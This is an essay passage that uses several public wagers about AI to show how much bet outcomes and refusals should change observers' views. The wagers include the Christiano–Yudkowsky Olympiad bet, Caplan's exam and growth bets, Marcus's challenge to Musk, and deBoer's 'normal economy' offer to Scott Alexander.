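On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025) quotes the conditions in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet access, and proofs written in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

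They might have had to argue about the deadline. Both had mentioned the end of 2025, but in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked that the bet count only an AI built before the contest. This more precise wording would have mattered if the first gold-level model had appeared in November.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had. An observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, moving the observer's trust in his view only from 50% to 52%. Someone who started at ten to one against Yudkowsky would need seven independent results like the gold medal to reach ten to one in his favour. The reverse shift would take 51 independent results like a missing medal.

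Even a two-to-one update may be too large. Christiano first wrote that observers should double the weight they give Yudkowsky if he won the bet. A reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano then moved his figure to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

Winning a bet between two people shows only that the winner's forecast was closer than the loser's. When Christiano published the terms, one trader pushed a Manifold market on whether an AI would win the gold medal down from 58% to 40%, and thought 40% was still too high. Yet a forecast of 40% would have been well above both Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8%.

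The result is only indirect evidence about takeoff. Christiano had written in advance that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. So little money had gone into AI for proving theorems that a surprise there would not count much against his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. But he also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on the steady growth of models.

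OpenAI's method does not fit that reason very well. Alexander Wei, the researcher who announced the result, said the company had not used a narrow method designed for the task. A general model that improves at many things, including mathematics, seems closer to the steady progress Christiano had described. The model also failed to solve the last of the six problems, and Christiano had said he would change his view less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest ones. The deeper dispute therefore depends largely on how the AI won, which the terms of the bet did not cover.

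Yudkowsky had suggested questions closer to takeoff, such as whether the world economy would double within four years before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, and offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end of the world looked close, when the money would be of little use to him. After the gold medal, one reader admitted to having lost track of the original disagreement.

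The effect on estimates of AI risk is smaller still. Christiano expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Someone who made the same change, and who thought such an AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, would raise her estimate of the total risk from AI built by 2040 from 2.5% to 4%. She would have no reason to change the 10% because of the Olympiad, and that is the estimate she and a developer are most likely to disagree about.

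According to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Michael Vassar bet another forum user $500 on the same question and asked how winning such bets could get people "actually updating". Christiano's approach seems the best available answer. He published how much each outcome would change his views before he knew the result, so readers can check whether he follows through.

### A bet on exam grades

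Caplan's bet with Matthew Barnett about AI's performance on exams changed one bettor's views years before its deadline. In January 2023, Caplan reported in *AI Bet!* that ChatGPT had got a D on his latest labour economics midterm. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly overhyped, and that excitement about AI looked like mass hysteria. Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, disagreed.

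By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it as he would a student. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A− on at least five of the six exams, and loses $500 otherwise. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace an unfair exam with an older one.

Barnett had to pay his $500 at the start. Invested at 5% a year, it would have grown to about $670 by the deadline. Assuming Caplan returns the $500 along with the winnings, Barnett therefore needed about a 67% chance of winning to break even, instead of 50%. Caplan's heirs also keep the money if either man dies first.

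Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, and Caplan reported that it got an A on the same midterm. One A did not decide the bet, and an AI that gets an A on 70% of such exams has only a 42% chance of getting at least five out of six. But Caplan could see how fast the models were improving, and by July 2023 he wrote that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". The bet appears to be still open in December 2026, with no public concession or payment.

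Caplan made that admission while announcing another bet against Barnett, the one on explosive growth by 2043. The new bet could be consistent with the admission. Suppose he began with a 5% chance that AI was one of the rare technologies that live up to their promise, and thought GPT-4 was four times as likely to get an A if AI was one of them. His estimate would rise to 17%. The growth bet has an implied probability of 20%, so he could take the exam result fully into account and still expect a small profit.

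Readers had warned Caplan about both parts of his reasoning. One commented under his announcement that someone who always bets against new technologies will be right at least 95% of the time and will miss every one that matters. Another doubted that passing exams had much economic value. If the second reader is right, Caplan was correct to change his mind about exams but not much about the economy. The exam bet was still useful because it gave a confident sceptic a specific reason to say in public that he had underestimated AI.

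### Feast or famine

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky covers both enormous growth and disaster. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if gross world product in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky's implied probability is therefore 16.7%.

An economy that quadruples in 20 years grows by an average of about 7.2% a year. At 3% a year, it would grow by only 80% over the same period. According to Bet On It, Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost in every 20-year period in human history.

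The terms suit someone who expects AI to change everything but has not decided whether the change will be good. They are less useful for judging how dangerous AI is. If Karnofsky wins because of fourfold growth, developers will claim credit for it. He would also win if output halved, even if the cause were a war that had nothing to do with AI.

Caplan also judges the bet, deciding whether it is "plausible" that either condition came true. If he or Karnofsky dies, the stakes are void, but a substitute judge still names a winner, and Tabarrok is the first choice for that role. Karnofsky's acceptance of these terms shows a good deal of trust in Caplan, who would damage a reputation worth more than $5,000 if he ruled unfairly.

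This bet may be between a capability sceptic and a developer. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, but Caplan introduces him only as a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, so he may have agreed the terms before then. Either way, inside knowledge would help him as little as it helps Ted Sanders, who took the other side of a similar question.

### Musk's silence

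Some challenges never become bets, and the challenger then uses the refusal as an argument. In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not.

*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) lists the five tests, of which an AI would have to pass three. Four of them, on films, novels, code and mathematical proofs, later went into Marcus's 10:1 bet with Miles Brundage. The fifth was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the $100,000, and others brought the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on the Long Bets website. Musk had not replied by 3 June, and no later reply is known.

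Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should either take the bet or admit that his predictions were "off-the-cuff hunches". They also called the sum "chump change" for him, which undercuts their argument. If $500,000 meant nothing to Musk, he had no financial reason to accept, and accepting would have required him to spend time negotiating terms that his critics had written.

Musk's silence is therefore very weak evidence that he was bluffing. Suppose he would accept such a challenge 5% of the time if he believed his forecast and 1% of the time if he didn't. His failure to accept is then only 1.04 times as likely if he was bluffing. Accepting would have been much stronger evidence that he was sincere, because it would be five times as likely if he believed his forecast.

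The offer was still useful to Marcus. His post about it had nearly 10,000 views within a couple of hours, and people started arguing about which of the tests AI would pass first.

### A normal economy in 2029

In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes him as saying that he chose economic measures because people can argue endlessly about terms like AGI. DeBoer listed 17 conditions and said he would lose if any of them failed. For example, unemployment must not exceed 18%, and total output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level.

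Alexander's reply appears in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026). He wrote that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that AGI might take a few more years to affect the economy this much. He was willing to make the same bet for 2036.

DeBoer considered this a retreat from an extravagant claim to a modest one, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). The accusation is valid only if the same person made both claims. Some company leaders had predicted that AI would take over most office work within a year or two, but Alexander was defending his own forecast.

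*My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026), published in June, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. It also gives a 25% chance that AI will then take less than three years to actually do half of those jobs. If the two are independent, the chance that AI has that ability by 2027 and is then adopted that quickly is about 6%, and in many of those cases AI would not be doing half of the jobs until after February 2029. On these figures, Alexander was right to refuse an even-odds bet. He wrote the forecast four months after the challenge, so it cannot prove what he believed at the time, but it matches his reply.

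Other people's forecasts also supported Alexander's refusal. In late February, the Manifold market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave deBoer a 61% chance on the original terms. At that probability, Alexander would have lost $1,100 on average.

DeBoer was most likely to lose on the condition that no official job category lose half its jobs. Traders disagreed about whether this meant broad categories or narrow ones such as interpreters and translators. Under the narrow reading, deBoer could lose if AI replaced those workers while the rest of the economy stayed much the same. In April, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* gave this condition a 71% chance of holding, the lowest of the 17. The others ranged from 78% to 92%. If all 17 were independent, deBoer's chance of winning would have been 8%, so traders evidently expected most of the conditions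 to hold or fail together.

If "the same bet" in Alexander's counter-offer meant the same limits over ten years, he could win because of a decade of good but ordinary growth. Output 35% above its starting level requires growth of about 10.5% a year over three years, but only 3% a year over ten. The S&P 500 share index would have to gain 48% a year to break deBoer's upper limit by 2029, but only 12.5% a year to break it by 2036. DeBoer had reason to turn down the counter-offer too, and the two could have fixed the problem by raising the limits in proportion to the time.

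If the economy is still normal in 2029, deBoer will deserve only a little credit for predicting it. If he gave disruption a 2% chance and Alexander gave it 10%, a normal economy would favour deBoer's forecast by 98 to 90, or about 1.1 to 1.

### When does a refusal count?

Offering a weak bet can draw the same accusation as refusing to bet. One forum author had put about a 60% chance on the sort of growth described in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. When a reader asked him to bet, he offered to bet only that American output would grow by at least 10% in at least one of the next 15 years. The reader replied that the author must be extremely cautious with money, not believe what he wrote, or have left out important qualifications.

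The author then said he put the chance of 10% growth by 2029 below 50%. His earlier figure of 60% had never included a date. His offer was weak compared with the scenario, but a bettor needs some margin for error, and someone who puts the chance at 60% has little at even odds. He gave a clearer forecast in response to the challenge, even though the two hadn't agreed on a bet.

The more often sincere people refuse bets, the less a refusal shows. If 90% of people who don't believe their own claim would turn down a particular offer, and 60% of those who do believe it would too, a refusal multiplies the odds that someone is bluffing by 1.5. Starting from a 50% probability of bluffing, a refusal raises it to 60%, while an acceptance lowers it to 20%. Five independent refusals would multiply the odds by nearly eight, but one person's refusals usually aren't independent, because someone who dislikes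 gambling or has no spare money will refuse every time.

Refusing a bet is stronger evidence that someone doubts their forecast when the offer uses their own claim and date, at odds well below their stated probability, with a stake they can afford and a judge they trust. If Musk had said 90%, and someone he respected had offered to let him write the tests, his silence would have been harder to excuse. A challenger who wants to know what someone believes should ask for a counter-offer. Alexander made one without being asked, so his refusal shows little doubt about his own forecast.

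Developers and risk critics have further reasons to refuse bets. An employer may forbid an employee to bet, and explaining why could reveal that he has inside information. Either side may also want better odds than their own beliefs would justify, in case the other side knows more. The available bets often suit moderate risk critics poorly. Tyler Cowen's challenge to bet against the stock market, for example, makes sense mainly for people who expect a disaster soon. A critic who sincerely gives extinction a 10% chance this century can still decline almost every wager offered on the subject.
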